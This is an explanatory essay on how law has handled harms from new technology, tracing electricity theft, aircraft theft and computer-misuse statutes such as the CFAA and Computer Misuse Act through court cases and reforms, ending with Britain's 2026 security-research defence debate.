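# Stretching Old Offences or Writing New Ones: How Law Has Met Harms from New Technology, and What Follows for Autonomous AI

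## What is the choice between stretching an old offence and writing a new one?

Legislators write criminal prohibitions with the tools of their own day in mind. When a later technology gives people a new way to do harm, a legal system has two main responses. A court can *stretch* an existing offence by interpreting it to cover the new conduct, without changing the text. Or the legislature can write a *new offence* (lawyers say *sui generis*, "of its own kind") specifically for the newly recognised harm. A *patch* falls between the two, as a small amendment that adds a technology to an old law or closes one gap in it.

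Courts and legislatures have had to choose between stretching an old offence and writing a new one for stolen electricity, stolen aeroplanes, computer intrusion, stalking, fraud and invasions of privacy. They now face the same choice over harms that AI systems cause without any person directing them. Stretching an old offence is quick, but it lets judges decide after the event that something was a crime. A new offence gives warning in advance, but it comes late, and its drafters may tie it so closely to current technology that it does not cover what comes next.

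### The parts of an offence

An offence normally has a *conduct element*, which is what a person must do or bring about, and a *mental element*, which is the state of mind the prosecution must prove, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk). It also has a *protected interest*, the good it exists to guard. The statute may never mention this interest, but judges consider it when the wording is unclear. In ordinary theft, the conduct is taking something that belongs to someone else, the mental element is an intention to appropriate it, and the protected interest is ownership.

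New technology can make any of these fail. The conduct element fails when its words describe the physical form that the harm used to take. For example, a ban on taking *things* may not cover electricity. The mental element fails when harm occurs without the required state of mind, as when a machine runs by itself and its owner neither wanted nor foresaw the result. The protected interest fails when the victim loses something other than what the law protects. If nobody can own a resource, a person who loses control of it has not lost ownership, even if the loss costs them money. This last failure is easy to overlook, because a judge can often read the words to fit the new facts and still be unable to explain what the offence is now for.

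A law is *brittle* if technical change can make it misfit in these ways, either too narrow to reach the harm its drafters aimed at or so broad that it catches conduct that hurts nobody. A *durable* law continues to reach its harm, and little else, without repeated repair. Technology-neutral drafting tries to achieve this by naming a harm instead of a device. Whether it succeeds is disputed, and settling the dispute takes more than one example.

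### Electricity

The classic example comes from Germany at the end of the nineteenth century. Section 242 of the criminal code defined theft as the taking of a "thing" (*Sache*). Gas counted as a thing because it fills space, so burning a neighbour's gas was theft. Steam power and water power were forces, so taking them was not. Electricity could have been classed as either. *Strafbare Entziehung elektrischer Energie durch Aufladen eines Mobiltelefons* (Brodowski, 2010), an article on whether charging a phone can be a crime, cites the two rulings in which the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, held that electricity was not a thing. Tapping the mains was therefore not theft.

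The bill moved quickly through the Reichstag, from its first reading on 27 February 1900 to becoming law on 9 April, according to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Elektrizität*, an entry in the index to the parliamentary record. *Strafgesetzbuch* (1951), an East German edition of the criminal laws, reprints the text. The Act punishes anyone who draws another's electrical energy from an installation "by means of a conductor" not meant for the proper withdrawal of energy, if they intend to appropriate the energy unlawfully. A second section punishes the same act with a fine or up to two years in prison when the aim is to cause someone else unlawful damage.

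The electricity offence takes its mental element directly from theft, but its conduct element is new. The protected interest also differs. On the prevailing view, as Brodowski reports it, the offence protects the right to decide how the energy is used, because German law does not recognise ownership of electricity.

The weakness of the offence is that it requires an improper conductor. A person who bypasses the meter with a wire commits it, but a person who cooks on someone else's electric stove without permission does not, because the stove's own cable is a proper conductor. By 1908 the Reichstag had adopted a resolution asking for a bill to protect electrical energy more effectively than the 1900 Act did, according to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's index.

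A century later the same clause caused the opposite difficulty. In 2009 a German employer dismissed a worker for charging a mobile phone at work, using electricity worth about 0.00014 euros, and the case reached a labour court before the employer withdrew the dismissal. On a widespread reading of today's version, section 248c of the criminal code, whether the worker also committed a crime can depend on whether the accused put the plug in the socket or found it already there. Brodowski thinks this distinction is artificial and argues that if the owner provided the socket for general use, plugging in the wrong device is only a breach of contract. A phrase chosen in 1900 to describe a wire on the mains thus makes the law too narrow for the stove and, on the common reading, too broad for the phone. The offence has still been useful, with 882 cases in 2007, and nobody disputes that it covers its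 central case.

Some German writers have suggested that the legislature did not need to write a new offence, because electrons are matter and a court could therefore treat electricity as a thing. Brodowski replies that the electrons in a circuit mostly shift about and balance out, and many end up back in the supplier's grid. The supplier's real loss is energy. A theft charge based on the electrons would fit the wording of the old offence but miss the interest at stake, because it would describe a trivial movement of electrons in order to punish the loss of energy.

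The Dutch Supreme Court took the opposite course on 23 May 1921. The accused had switched off an electricity meter at certain times and used power for free. Dutch theft law covered taking a "good", and the court held that electricity was one because people can control it, so no new statute was needed. In 1982 the same court extended this reasoning, holding that money in a bank account was a good that a person could embezzle.

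The wording limited what each court could do, since "good" is a broader word than "thing", but much also depended on how each court saw its job. East German law shows this. *Strafrecht DDR Lehrkommentar StGB* (1969), a commentary on the country's new criminal code, treated the taking of electricity as ordinary theft that needed no special rule, because it made no economic difference whether someone took a solid object, a battery, gas or current. A court decision in the legal journal Neue Justiz (1971) concerned a man who had repeatedly broken the seal on a meter and bypassed it, costing the supplier 1,562.64 marks. The court set aside the judgment against him, but it accepted that electricity was a *Sache*, the same word on which the prosecution had failed under the Kaiser.

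Germany's special statute covered only electricity. On 18 September 2024 the Higher Regional Court in Braunschweig ruled in the case of a man alleged to have helped someone set up a digital wallet, learned the 24-word phrase that opened it, and moved the victim's crypto assets elsewhere. The court held that crypto assets are not things because they have no physical existence, according to heise online's *Higher Regional Court*, a news report on the ruling. That excluded theft, and the court found no other offence that fitted. Nadeborn and Rädecke (2025), in *Strafbarkeitslücke beim Kryptodiebstahl*, call the result a gap in criminal liability. They point out that the way a person gets hold of someone's keys may well be criminal, as data espionage, extortion or theft. The gap concerns the transfer that follows, which causes the victim's financial loss.

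English law handled a similar problem with a wider word, because the Theft Act 1968 protects "property". In *Rex v Andrew Lakeman* (2026), the Court of Appeal held that this included gold pieces in the online game Old School RuneScape, overturning a first-instance ruling, as Cadbury explains in *Criminal Liability for Virtual Assets*. The Supreme Court later refused the defendant permission to appeal. The 1968 statute thus covered game currency with no amendment to its definition, while Germany, which had written a precise new offence for the previous intangible, again had a gap in its law, as it had before 1900.

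### What holds courts back

Courts do not stretch an old offence whenever the harm is obvious, mainly because of the *legality principle*, the rule that nobody may be punished for conduct the law did not already make criminal. Hasnas (2026) notes that most American law students learn it early in their first criminal law course, in its Latin form, *nullum crimen sine lege*, "no crime without law". Under this rule, conduct is not criminal merely because it is harmful or immoral. According to *Principle of Legality*, a chapter of an American criminal law text, the definition of a crime in the United States today generally has to come from a legislature. It also has to come before the act.

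Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, quotes the legal scholar Beth Van Schaack on several narrower rules that follow from the principle: legislatures must draft crimes with precision, courts must not extend them by analogy, and ambiguity must be resolved in the accused's favour. American lawyers call the last of these the *rule of lenity*, and it applies where real ambiguity remains in a criminal statute. Extending a crime by analogy means punishing conduct that its wording does not cover, on the ground that it resembles conduct that the wording does cover.

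The principle is newer than its Latin wording suggests. Kjær, in *Mellem Skylla og Charybdis*, a history of the principle in Danish criminal law, dates its arrival there to section 1 of the criminal code of 1866. Danish courts had previously had broad discretion, which Kjær connects with the lack of a comprehensive and systematic code. The connection makes sense, because judges can hardly keep to a list of crimes that no legislature has drawn up.

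In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), an American court declined to stretch an old offence. A jury had found William McBoyle guilty of arranging for a stolen aeroplane to be taken from Ottawa, Illinois, to Guymon, Oklahoma, and the trial court sentenced him to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine. He was charged under the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919, which covered automobiles, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane propels itself and does not run on rails, so the government had a decent case on a literal reading.

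The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes conceded that "vehicle" could in principle include aircraft, but said that in everyday speech it meant something that moves on land, and everything else on the list moved on land. Congress had known about aeroplanes in 1919 but had not mentioned them in its reports or debates. Holmes admitted that criminals are unlikely to read the statute before they steal, but he thought it reasonable to give the world "fair warning" of what the law would punish, in language ordinary people would understand. He then rejected two arguments that come up whenever a court considers stretching an offence: that the same policy applies to the new device, and that the legislature would probably have used broader words if it had thought about it.

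Congress took fourteen years to fill the gap. US Congress' *An Act To amend the Act of October 29, 1919* (1945) inserted "or aircraft" after "motor vehicle" and defined aircraft to include any flying contrivance "now known or hereafter invented". That definition covered future aircraft but no other kind of craft. Congress did not add boats until 2006, and the offence in the US Code's *Transportation of stolen vehicles* now reads "motor vehicle, vessel, or aircraft". Each amendment was clear and easy to make, but the next kind of craft would need another.

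The Nazi regime allowed judges to convict by analogy, and Article 103(2) of Germany's post-war constitution, the Basic Law, forbids it. The electricity rulings are the standard teaching example of the rule, which helps explain why the Braunschweig judges did not try to classify a blockchain entry as a thing. But the ban does not settle where broad interpretation ends and analogy starts. In *Mutlangen* (1986), Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, considered whether lower courts had crossed that line when they treated sit-down demonstrations as coercion by "force". The eight judges split evenly, so the court could not find a violation.

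European human rights law tries to draw the line by what an accused person could have foreseen. The leading authority, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995), did not involve technology. An English jury had convicted a man of having raped his wife in September 1990. He argued that the common law then still gave husbands an immunity, which a 1736 book by the judge Sir Matthew Hale had set out. The Court of Appeal did not declare the immunity obsolete until March 1991, in another man's case, and the House of Lords agreed that October. He said his conviction therefore punished him under a rule that judges had made after the act, contrary to Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

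The court in Strasbourg unanimously disagreed. It accepted that Article 7 forbids judges to extend criminal law against the accused by analogy. But every legal system needs some judicial interpretation, and Article 7 lets judges clarify the law gradually if the result is "consistent with the essence of the offence and could reasonably be foreseen". Both conditions held, because non-consensual intercourse was the essence of rape, and since 1949 English courts had been adding exceptions to the husband's immunity until little of it remained.

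The applicant's case had some force. Parliament had considered the question in 1976 and left the immunity in place. In November 1990, two months after the offence, two High Court judges gave opposite answers within about a fortnight. If they could not agree on the law, it is hard to see how a layman could have predicted it. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined the complaint first, rejected it by only eleven votes to six. The applicant also pointed to a real difference between legislation and judicial rulings. An Act of Parliament abolishing the immunity would have applied only from its own date, whereas a ruling reaches back to conduct that has already happened because, as his trial judge put it, in English theory the common law is deemed always to have been what it "is currently declared to be".

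The *S.W.* test favours extending offences to new technology in small steps. A court that extends an offence to a new device after a series of similar decisions can cite those decisions as warning. The first court to face the device has no such decisions to cite and has to rely on the essence of the offence. If Article 7 had existed in 1921, the Dutch electricity ruling would probably have met the essence requirement, since the accused took something valuable that another party produced and sold, and did not pay for it. It is less certain that the ruling was foreseeable, because the best-known rulings in neighbouring jurisdictions had gone the other way.

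### Why civil claims and regulations stretch further

These limits apply to criminal law. Article 7 covers criminal offences and penalties, and ordering a person to pay for electricity they used is not a punishment. When a machine or a stranger has already caused a loss, somebody has to bear it, and a civil court only decides who. If the judge stretches a claim to cover new facts, the loser may feel some unfair surprise, but they have to pay money rather than face a prison term or a criminal record.

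Civil claims also tend to rest on broader ideas. Breach of contract does not depend on what kind of object changed hands. Unjust enrichment, the claim that someone must give up a gain made at another's expense, does not require a physical thing. Negligence asks whether a person took reasonable care, so the claimant can usually succeed without proving that the defendant intended the harm. In Brodowski's phone charger example, the employer may still have remedies in contract or employment law even where section 248c does not apply, and a person with no contract may owe the value of the electricity as enrichment. Brodowski thinks this is how it should be, because criminal law should be the last resort.

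Regulation is flexible because a legislature can give an agency a general goal and let it write the detailed rules. The agency can revise those rules for future conduct without waiting for a new statute, and it can order a company to stop doing something before anyone considers punishment. But the more a regulator relies on heavy fines for past conduct, the more it faces the criminal courts' problem of giving people fair warning.

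Civil law is flexible, but it cannot replace criminal law. A civil claim needs a victim who knows who caused the harm and can afford to sue, and a defendant with money. Criminal law can also keep pace with civil law. In *Lakeman* the judges could decide that game gold was property for the purposes of theft without deciding whether it was property in civil law. Lewis Silkin's *Pixel plunder* (2026) notes that they also said it met the usual civil tests, including that one person's use of the asset must exclude another's. Parliament had passed the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 only the month before the ruling, so a criminal court was among the first to say what kind of property a virtual coin might be.

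## Did computer intrusion need its own crime, and have the hacking statutes lasted?

When people began misusing other people's computers in the 1970s, prosecutors had no hacking law, so they usually charged theft. But computer misuse often lacked an element of that offence.

Charles Lund, the doctoral student in *Lund v. Commonwealth* (1977), used his university's computer for his dissertation without an account of his own. His adviser admitted neglecting to arrange one. Prosecutors charged Lund with grand larceny and estimated that he might have used as much as $26,384 of computer time. Virginia's Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the conduct element of larceny required taking goods that could be carried away, and neither the use of a machine nor the labour of its staff qualified. Lund had also taken print-outs, but they were worth no more than scrap paper to anyone else. The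 next year, Virginia's legislature amended the law to make computer time and services property.

*Oxford v Moss*, an English case reported in 1979, involved no computer, but it ruled out a charge that would have fitted many hacking cases, theft of information. A Liverpool engineering student obtained the proof of an exam paper, intending to read it and return it. The prosecution therefore accused him of stealing the confidential information on the paper rather than the paper itself. The Divisional Court held that this information was not property under the Theft Act 1968. The university had lost secrecy, which the law of theft does not protect. Someone who copies a confidential file leaves its owner in much the same position, because the owner still has the file but has lost its secrecy.

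The obstacle in *State v. McGraw* (1985) was intent. Michael McGraw, a computer operator for the city of Indianapolis, used the city's computer to keep records for a private business selling a diet product. Indiana's Supreme Court was willing to assume that computer use could be property. But the city paid a flat rate for the service, so McGraw's records cost it nothing, and they did not interfere with anyone else's use. The court compared him to an employee who keeps personal things on an empty office shelf, and found no intention to deprive the city of anything.

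### The Prestel case

The best-known British failure began with Prestel, a British Telecom service whose subscribers dialled in by telephone to read pages and send messages. Each had an identification number and a password. In the mid-1980s two computer enthusiasts, Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold, logged in with other people's numbers and passwords. Schifreen had reportedly found the first pair by typing a row of twos and then the password 1234. They looked around the system and got into the Duke of Edinburgh's mailbox.

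They had not physically taken anything, and *Oxford v Moss* had held that information could not be stolen. English law had an offence of dishonestly using electricity, and a remote intruder does make someone else's computer draw a little more power. But that charge, like the electron theory of electricity theft, would have punished a trivial loss rather than the real one, and prosecutors chose forgery instead.

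Section 1 of the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 punished a person who made a "false instrument", intending to get somebody to accept it as genuine and so act to their own or another's prejudice. The definition of an instrument included a disc, tape or other device on which information was "recorded or stored" electronically. The Act also treated making a machine respond as equivalent to deceiving a person. The prosecution could therefore argue as follows:

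1. When Gold or Schifreen typed in a number and password, a part of the Prestel computer called the user segment held them while the system checked them.
2. For that moment the user segment was a device on which information was recorded or stored.
3. It was false, because it appeared to carry details that an authorised subscriber had entered.
4. The computer accepted it as genuine and let the intruder in, to British Telecom's prejudice.

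The jury convicted, and the judge fined Schifreen £750 and Gold £600. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 1987. One difficulty was that the same computer had to be both the forged document and the victim of the forgery. The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Lane, called the prosecution a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into an Act that did not fit them. He said the two men had in essence got into a data bank by a trick, which was not a crime, and that it was for Parliament to make it one.

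The House of Lords agreed in 1988. Lord Brandon rejected the second step of the argument. He reasoned that recording or storing information ordinarily means keeping it for an appreciable time so that someone can retrieve it later. The user segment held the password only for an instant and then cleared it. The ruling depended on how long a computer kept a password, which has little to do with why anyone minded the intrusion. The result might have been different if the system had kept a log of passwords.

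### The stretches that worked

Some prosecutors were more successful. After leaving a job at a Maryland computer company, Bertram Seidlitz dialled into its system and copied the source code of its text editor, WYLBUR. In *United States v. Seidlitz* (1978), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction for wire fraud, which requires the use of an interstate wire in a scheme to obtain money or property by deceit. The jury was entitled to find that the software was property, because the company had spent money on it and gained a competitive advantage from it. The interstate element was met because Seidlitz had made two of the calls from an office in Virginia. Calls from his home in Maryland could not have supported the charge, although they did the company just as much harm.

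English prosecutors succeeded with criminal damage. In *Cox v Riley* (1986), a worker had erased the programs from a plastic circuit card that controlled a computerised saw. The Criminal Damage Act 1971 protected only tangible property, and the defendant argued that a program is not tangible. The Divisional Court held that the card was tangible and had been damaged, because it no longer worked the saw and restoring it would take time and money.

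In *R v Whiteley* (1991) the Court of Appeal extended this reasoning to a remote intruder. Nicholas Whiteley had broken into the academic network JANET, deleted and added files, and changed passwords. He argued that he had altered only information. Lord Lane replied that the Act required the damaged property to be tangible, but not the damage itself. Whiteley had rearranged magnetic particles on the universities' disks and made the disks less useful to their owners.

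I think *Whiteley* was almost as artificial as the Prestel prosecution, because nobody at the universities was concerned about magnetic particles.

The difference is that the damage charge matched the harm. The universities had lost the use of their files, and the offence of criminal damage exists to protect the usefulness of property. The offence of forgery protects people's trust in documents, which Gold and Schifreen had not undermined.

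So existing offences covered much computer misuse, including copying valuable software by deceit and wrecking data. They did not cover a person who guessed a password, looked around and left. Anyone who wanted to punish that needed a new offence, and had to explain why the intrusion was wrong even though the intruder took and broke nothing.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, argued in a 1989 report that computer intrusion needed its own crime because an owner who discovers an intruder cannot tell what the intruder has changed, and may have to check or rebuild the whole system. Wilson (2019), in *Computer (Mis)use and the Law*, describes this as a justification based on integrity, under which digital trespass was a new wrong because it compromised the computer itself. On this account the law protected machines and programs, and any protection for the information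 inside them was incidental.

### Two statutes built on permission

Congress legislated first, in 1984, with a narrow law covering national security secrets, financial records and government computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 turned it into a general hacking statute. In Britain, a backbench MP, Michael Colvin, took up the Law Commission's proposals, and the Computer Misuse Act (CMA) became law on 29 June 1990. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data Use and Access Bill* (2024), Lord Clement-Jones traced the Act largely to the Prestel break-in.

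Both legislatures have returned to their statutes several times.

| Year | Statute | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | US forerunner of the CFAA | Offences limited to secrets, financial records and government computers |
| 1986 | CFAA | New offences of computer fraud, damage and trafficking in passwords |
| 1990 | CMA | Offences of unauthorised access, access with intent to commit a further crime, and unauthorised modification |
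| 1994 | CFAA | Right for victims to sue |
| 1996 | CFAA | Coverage of any "protected computer", including one used in interstate commerce, and of any kind of information |
| 2001 | CFAA | Coverage of computers abroad that affect US commerce |
| 2006 | CMA | Impairment offence in place of modification; new offence concerning hacking tools; higher penalties |
| 2008 | CFAA | No further need for an interstate communication when someone obtains information |
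| 2015 | CMA | New offence of causing or risking serious damage |

The central American offence now applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. Almost every computer with an internet connection is a "protected computer" under the statute, and reading information on a screen counts as obtaining it. The other elements are so easily met that the offence depends almost entirely on whether the person had permission. Congress did not define "access" or "without authorization". It defined exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter", but this leaves unclear what a person is "entitled" to obtain or alter.

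Section 1 of the CMA is broader still in one respect, because the intruder need not gain access. A person commits the offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if they know that the access is unauthorised. Typing a wrong password can be enough. The owner need not have protected the system either, whereas Germany's data espionage offence applies only if the offender overcomes special protection against access to the data.

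Parliament left "computer" undefined so that the Act would not become outdated, and that decision has held up well, though it caused trouble in the first year. Sean Cropp had entered a false discount into a former employer's till computer, and a trial judge acquitted him because he read the Act as requiring one computer to gain access to another. The Court of Appeal corrected that reading in 1992. Congress defined the term and excluded automated typewriters and hand-held calculators, but the rest of its definition was broad enough that a federal appeals court applied it to an ordinary mobile phone in 2011. Neither legislature has had to rewrite its statute to cover laptops, smartphones or cloud servers.

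The concept of permission has held up much less well. In 1986 a typical computer had an owner, a list of users and a password, so someone who used a stranger's password plainly lacked permission. Website owners later opened their machines to the whole world, on conditions that hardly anyone reads.

The American law professor Orin Kerr identified this problem early, in *Cybercrime's Scope* (2003). Kerr distinguished limits set by code, such as a password check, from limits set by a contract or policy, which the owner trusts the user to obey. Kerr argued that courts should read "without authorization" to cover only people who get around a restriction in the code, either by pretending to be someone else or by exploiting a flaw. Otherwise, anyone who publishes a website could make conduct criminal by forbidding it in the site's terms. Kerr would read "access" broadly, as any successful interaction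 with a computer, as long as "without authorization" was read narrowly.

However, this approach lets off insiders. An employee with a valid login who sells the customer list has not bypassed any code-based restriction. Kerr replied that other laws, such as those on trade secrets, deal with disloyal employees, so a hacking statute need not.

### How far the American statute reached

The danger that Kerr described became real in *United States v. Drew*. Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, helped create a MySpace profile for an invented boy, which she and others used to befriend and then reject 13-year-old Megan Meier. Megan killed herself in October 2006. Missouri prosecutors found no state offence that covered Drew's conduct. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace had its servers, argued that Drew had accessed those servers without authorization because she had broken the site's terms,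 which required truthful information.

In 2008 the jury rejected the felony version of the charge and convicted Drew of misdemeanours, which Judge George Wu set aside in 2009. He accepted that, under the statute's wording, breaking a website's terms could make access unauthorised, but held that the statute would be unconstitutionally vague if that alone were enough to convict. Users would have no fair warning, website owners would in effect be writing the criminal law, and prosecutors could choose among millions of people who had understated their age. Drew was accused of cruelty to a child, but the hacking charge would have been just as strong if she had used the false profile to be kind.

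Employees who misused their access were a harder problem, and the appeals courts split. In 2010 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a Social Security worker who had looked up women in a government database for personal reasons, against the agency's rules. The Ninth Circuit ruled the other way in *United States v. Nosal* (2012). David Nosal had left the recruitment firm Korn/Ferry and persuaded former colleagues to download names from its database to help start a competitor. The colleagues had valid logins, but company policy barred them from using the data that way.

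Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for nine of the eleven judges, held that the colleagues had not exceeded authorized access, because the phrase referred to limits on getting information, not on using it. On the government's reading, an employee who played sudoku on a work computer against office policy could be a federal criminal. Kozinski relied on the rule of lenity and rejected the government's assurance that it would not prosecute trivial cases as an answer to this problem. Two judges dissented, pointing out that Nosal's colleagues were accused of helping to steal from their employer, not of playing sudoku.

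The US Supreme Court settled the split in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database. The man who paid him was working with the FBI. Van Buren used his valid login, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him, and he received 18 months in prison.

The court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Much of Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion concerns the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain". The government took it to mean "in those circumstances", so that a search for a bad reason would violate the statute. Barrett took it to refer to the method the statute had just mentioned, which was using a computer that the person has permission to access. The test on that reading is whether the person was entitled to get the information through that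 computer at all, and Van Buren was, whatever his motive.

The history of the text also helped him. The 1984 law had expressly covered people who used their access "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend", but Congress removed those words in 1986. Barrett described the resulting test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a particular file or database within it. She added that the government's reading would make millions of people criminals for breaking their employers' computer rules, though she treated this as extra support for the conclusion she had drawn from the text.

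Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, relied on ordinary property law, under which a valet with permission to park a customer's car may not take it for a joyride. The analogy is fair, and it shows the drawback of the majority's reading. Van Buren had abused a police database for money, and the main federal hacking law no longer covered what he did.

The court did not fully adopt Kerr's approach. In a footnote it left open whether a gate must be a technical barrier or can also be a contract or policy. It also did not decide what happens when an owner withdraws permission. Nosal had lost on that point in a second appeal in 2016, after helpers whose own logins the firm had cancelled used a current employee's password. Public websites may have no gate at all, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit thought that a company collecting public LinkedIn profiles was probably not acting without authorization.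 A newer variant is now before the courts in Amazon's suit against Perplexity, over an AI agent that shops with a customer's permission but against Amazon's wishes.

### The same problem in Britain

British courts had dealt with facts like Van Buren's more than twenty years earlier. In *DPP v Bignell* (1998), two police officers had used the Police National Computer to get details of cars for private reasons. The Divisional Court held that they had not committed the section 1 offence, since they had authority to access that kind of data. The House of Lords rejected this reasoning in *Allison* (1999), where an American Express employee had looked up customer accounts outside those assigned to her and passed on the details for use in fraud. The Lords held that authority to view some accounts was not authority to view others of the same kind. They accepted that the result in *Bignell* might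 still be right on its facts, because the officers had asked an operator to run the searches and the operator was authorised to do so.

The CMA does define unauthorised access. Access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access of that kind and lacks consent from someone who is. The offence therefore depends largely on the owner's consent, to which the owner can attach almost any condition. In *Ellis v DPP* (2001), a graduate had used university computers that other people had left logged in, mainly to browse websites. He argued that this was like picking up a discarded newspaper, but he lost. His conduct was similar to Lund's in Virginia, but the prosecution no longer had to prove that anything had been taken.

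Wilson argues that section 1 has outgrown its justification. The offence was meant to guard the integrity of machines, but because an owner can let each user access some data and not other data, it now protects information, which the general criminal law mostly does not. Terms of service and workplace policies turn what would otherwise be a civil wrong into a crime simply because someone used a computer to commit it. Wilson also worries that section 1 is so broad and so easy to prove that it may be displacing the broader offences it was supposed to supplement.

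That criticism seems right about the text, but it is harder to say how often prosecutors have exploited the breadth, because they use the Act sparingly. In the late 2010s they brought around fifty cases a year in England and Wales in which a CMA offence was the main charge, while official crime surveys estimated hundreds of thousands of computer misuse incidents or more. Federal CFAA prosecutions also appear to have been few, with the low hundreds of defendants a year at most. Many intruders are abroad or never identified, and prosecutors often prefer a fraud charge when money has gone missing. The breadth of the statutes has mattered more to people who were easy to find, such as employees and security researchers.

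### Too narrow for a flood of email

The CMA had the opposite weakness with attacks that shut a computer down without breaking into it. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends a system so much traffic that it can no longer serve its real users. *Computer Misuse Act 1990* (1990) describes its purpose as "securing computer material against unauthorised access or modification", and a flood of traffic may involve neither.

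David Lennon was a teenager when the insurance company Domestic & General dismissed him. In early 2004 he used a program called Avalanche to send the company about five million emails, most of which appeared to come from its human resources manager. Prosecutors charged him with unauthorised modification, on the basis that each email added data to the company's server. The district judge ruled that Lennon had no case to answer. He reasoned that an email server exists to receive email, so the company had consented to each message, and that the number of messages did not make the modifications unauthorised.

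The Divisional Court reversed that decision in *DPP v Lennon* (2006). It agreed that a company with an email address normally consents to receiving email, but held that this consent does not cover messages sent to disrupt the system. Similarly, a householder lets people walk up the path and put letters through the door, but does not agree to have the letterbox choked with rubbish. Lennon later pleaded guilty and received a two-month curfew.

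The court had stretched a statute that was only sixteen years old. But the argument relied on the emails having changed the server's contents, and other kinds of flood might tie up a connection without changing them. Parliament was already amending the Act. The Police and Justice Act 2006 replaced the offence of unauthorised modification with one covering any unauthorised act done with intent to impair the operation of a computer, or with recklessness as to whether it would, and raised the maximum sentence to ten years. The new wording describes the harm without specifying the technique, and it has not needed a comparable fix since.

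The CFAA handled these attacks more easily. After its early amendments, its damage offence covered anyone who knowingly sent a program, code or command and so intentionally caused damage without authorization. Damage included making a system unavailable. The Act's difficulties with damage concerned the mental element, as in *United States v. Morris* (1991), where the defendant had not meant his worm to cause the harm it did.

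Britain's 2015 amendment addressed more serious harm. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, described the proposed offence as covering unauthorised acts, whether intentional or reckless, that cause serious damage or create a significant risk of it. Here too, the drafters specified the result but not the method. The maximum sentence was 14 years, or life where the act caused or risked death, illness or injury.

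### Researchers and prosecutors' promises

Security researchers often look for flaws in other people's systems without permission, so that someone can fix them. Good motives are no defence under a law based on permission. Daniel Cuthbert, a British security consultant, gave £30 to a tsunami appeal through its website, then began to suspect that the site was fraudulent. He tested it by altering the web address to try to reach other directories. He did no damage, and the magistrates' court accepted that he meant none, but in 2005 it convicted him under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and fined him £400.

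The United States has dealt with this problem mainly through prosecutorial policy. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to the public. Someone who finds a flaw and uses it to extort the owner does not qualify. The policy also rules out charges based only on conduct such as embellishing a dating profile or checking sports scores at work, which were stock examples in litigation over how much the statute covers.

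This was an improvement for researchers, and it took effect without a vote in Congress. But the department can withdraw it just as easily, defendants cannot enforce it in court, and it does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue under the CFAA. Kozinski's objection in *Nosal*, that people should not have to depend on a prosecutor's restraint, also applies to a written promise, though with less force.

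British researchers have had to rely on weaker assurances. In The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, a researcher who works with the police says they confessed to a senior officer that they had entered a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told the researcher not to worry, because the Crown Prosecution Service would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups pointed out that nobody can get professional insurance on the basis of such an assurance.

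### The British reform of 2026

Campaigners have pressed for a statutory defence since 2020 and have come close several times. One amendment, published by UK Parliament, would have protected a person whose actions were "necessary for the detection or prevention of crime" or justified in the public interest. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected such amendments in January 2025 because they could give cyber criminals a loophole.

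The government's position shifted that December, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said it was looking at a defence for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities", according to *Latest News* from the CyberUp Campaign, the industry group behind much of the lobbying. MPs tried again in February 2026, when the opposition's Ben Spencer proposed requiring ministers to review the need for a defence within a year (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). The sponsors withdrew that clause and a related one after ministers gave assurances. By March the Conservative front bench in the Lords was also backing an update to the law (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

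In the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out its plans for the parliamentary session, the government promised to include the reform in a National Security Bill. Computer Weekly reports that the bill would also create Cyber Crime Risk Orders to control offenders' behaviour, and new powers to search people suspected of hiding evidence for someone else. CyberUp called the announcement a turning point, but said the test would be whether the defence was clear and workable.

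Eight days later The Record described the plans, citing people the government had briefed. The defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems, which commercial services based abroad already do continuously. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, so they could not check whether it was real or how serious it was. System owners routinely ask for that proof before they act. Only British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, about 300 people in an industry of nearly 70,000.

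Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, objected that tying the defence to professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Many people who report flaws are hobbyists, academics or independent bug hunters. The proposal would probably not have helped Cuthbert, because he went beyond scanning and tried to reach directories on one particular site.

The government's worry about loopholes deserves some weight, because intruders would certainly claim to be researchers and a jury might find it hard to tell which of them were. But the law can require evidence of good faith, such as prompt disclosure to the owner and care to avoid harm, without limiting the defence to a few hundred people. Industry representatives told The Record that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive rules and that none has reported trouble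 prosecuting cybercriminals. They have an interest in saying so, though the Home Office said it was consulting other countries about their approaches.

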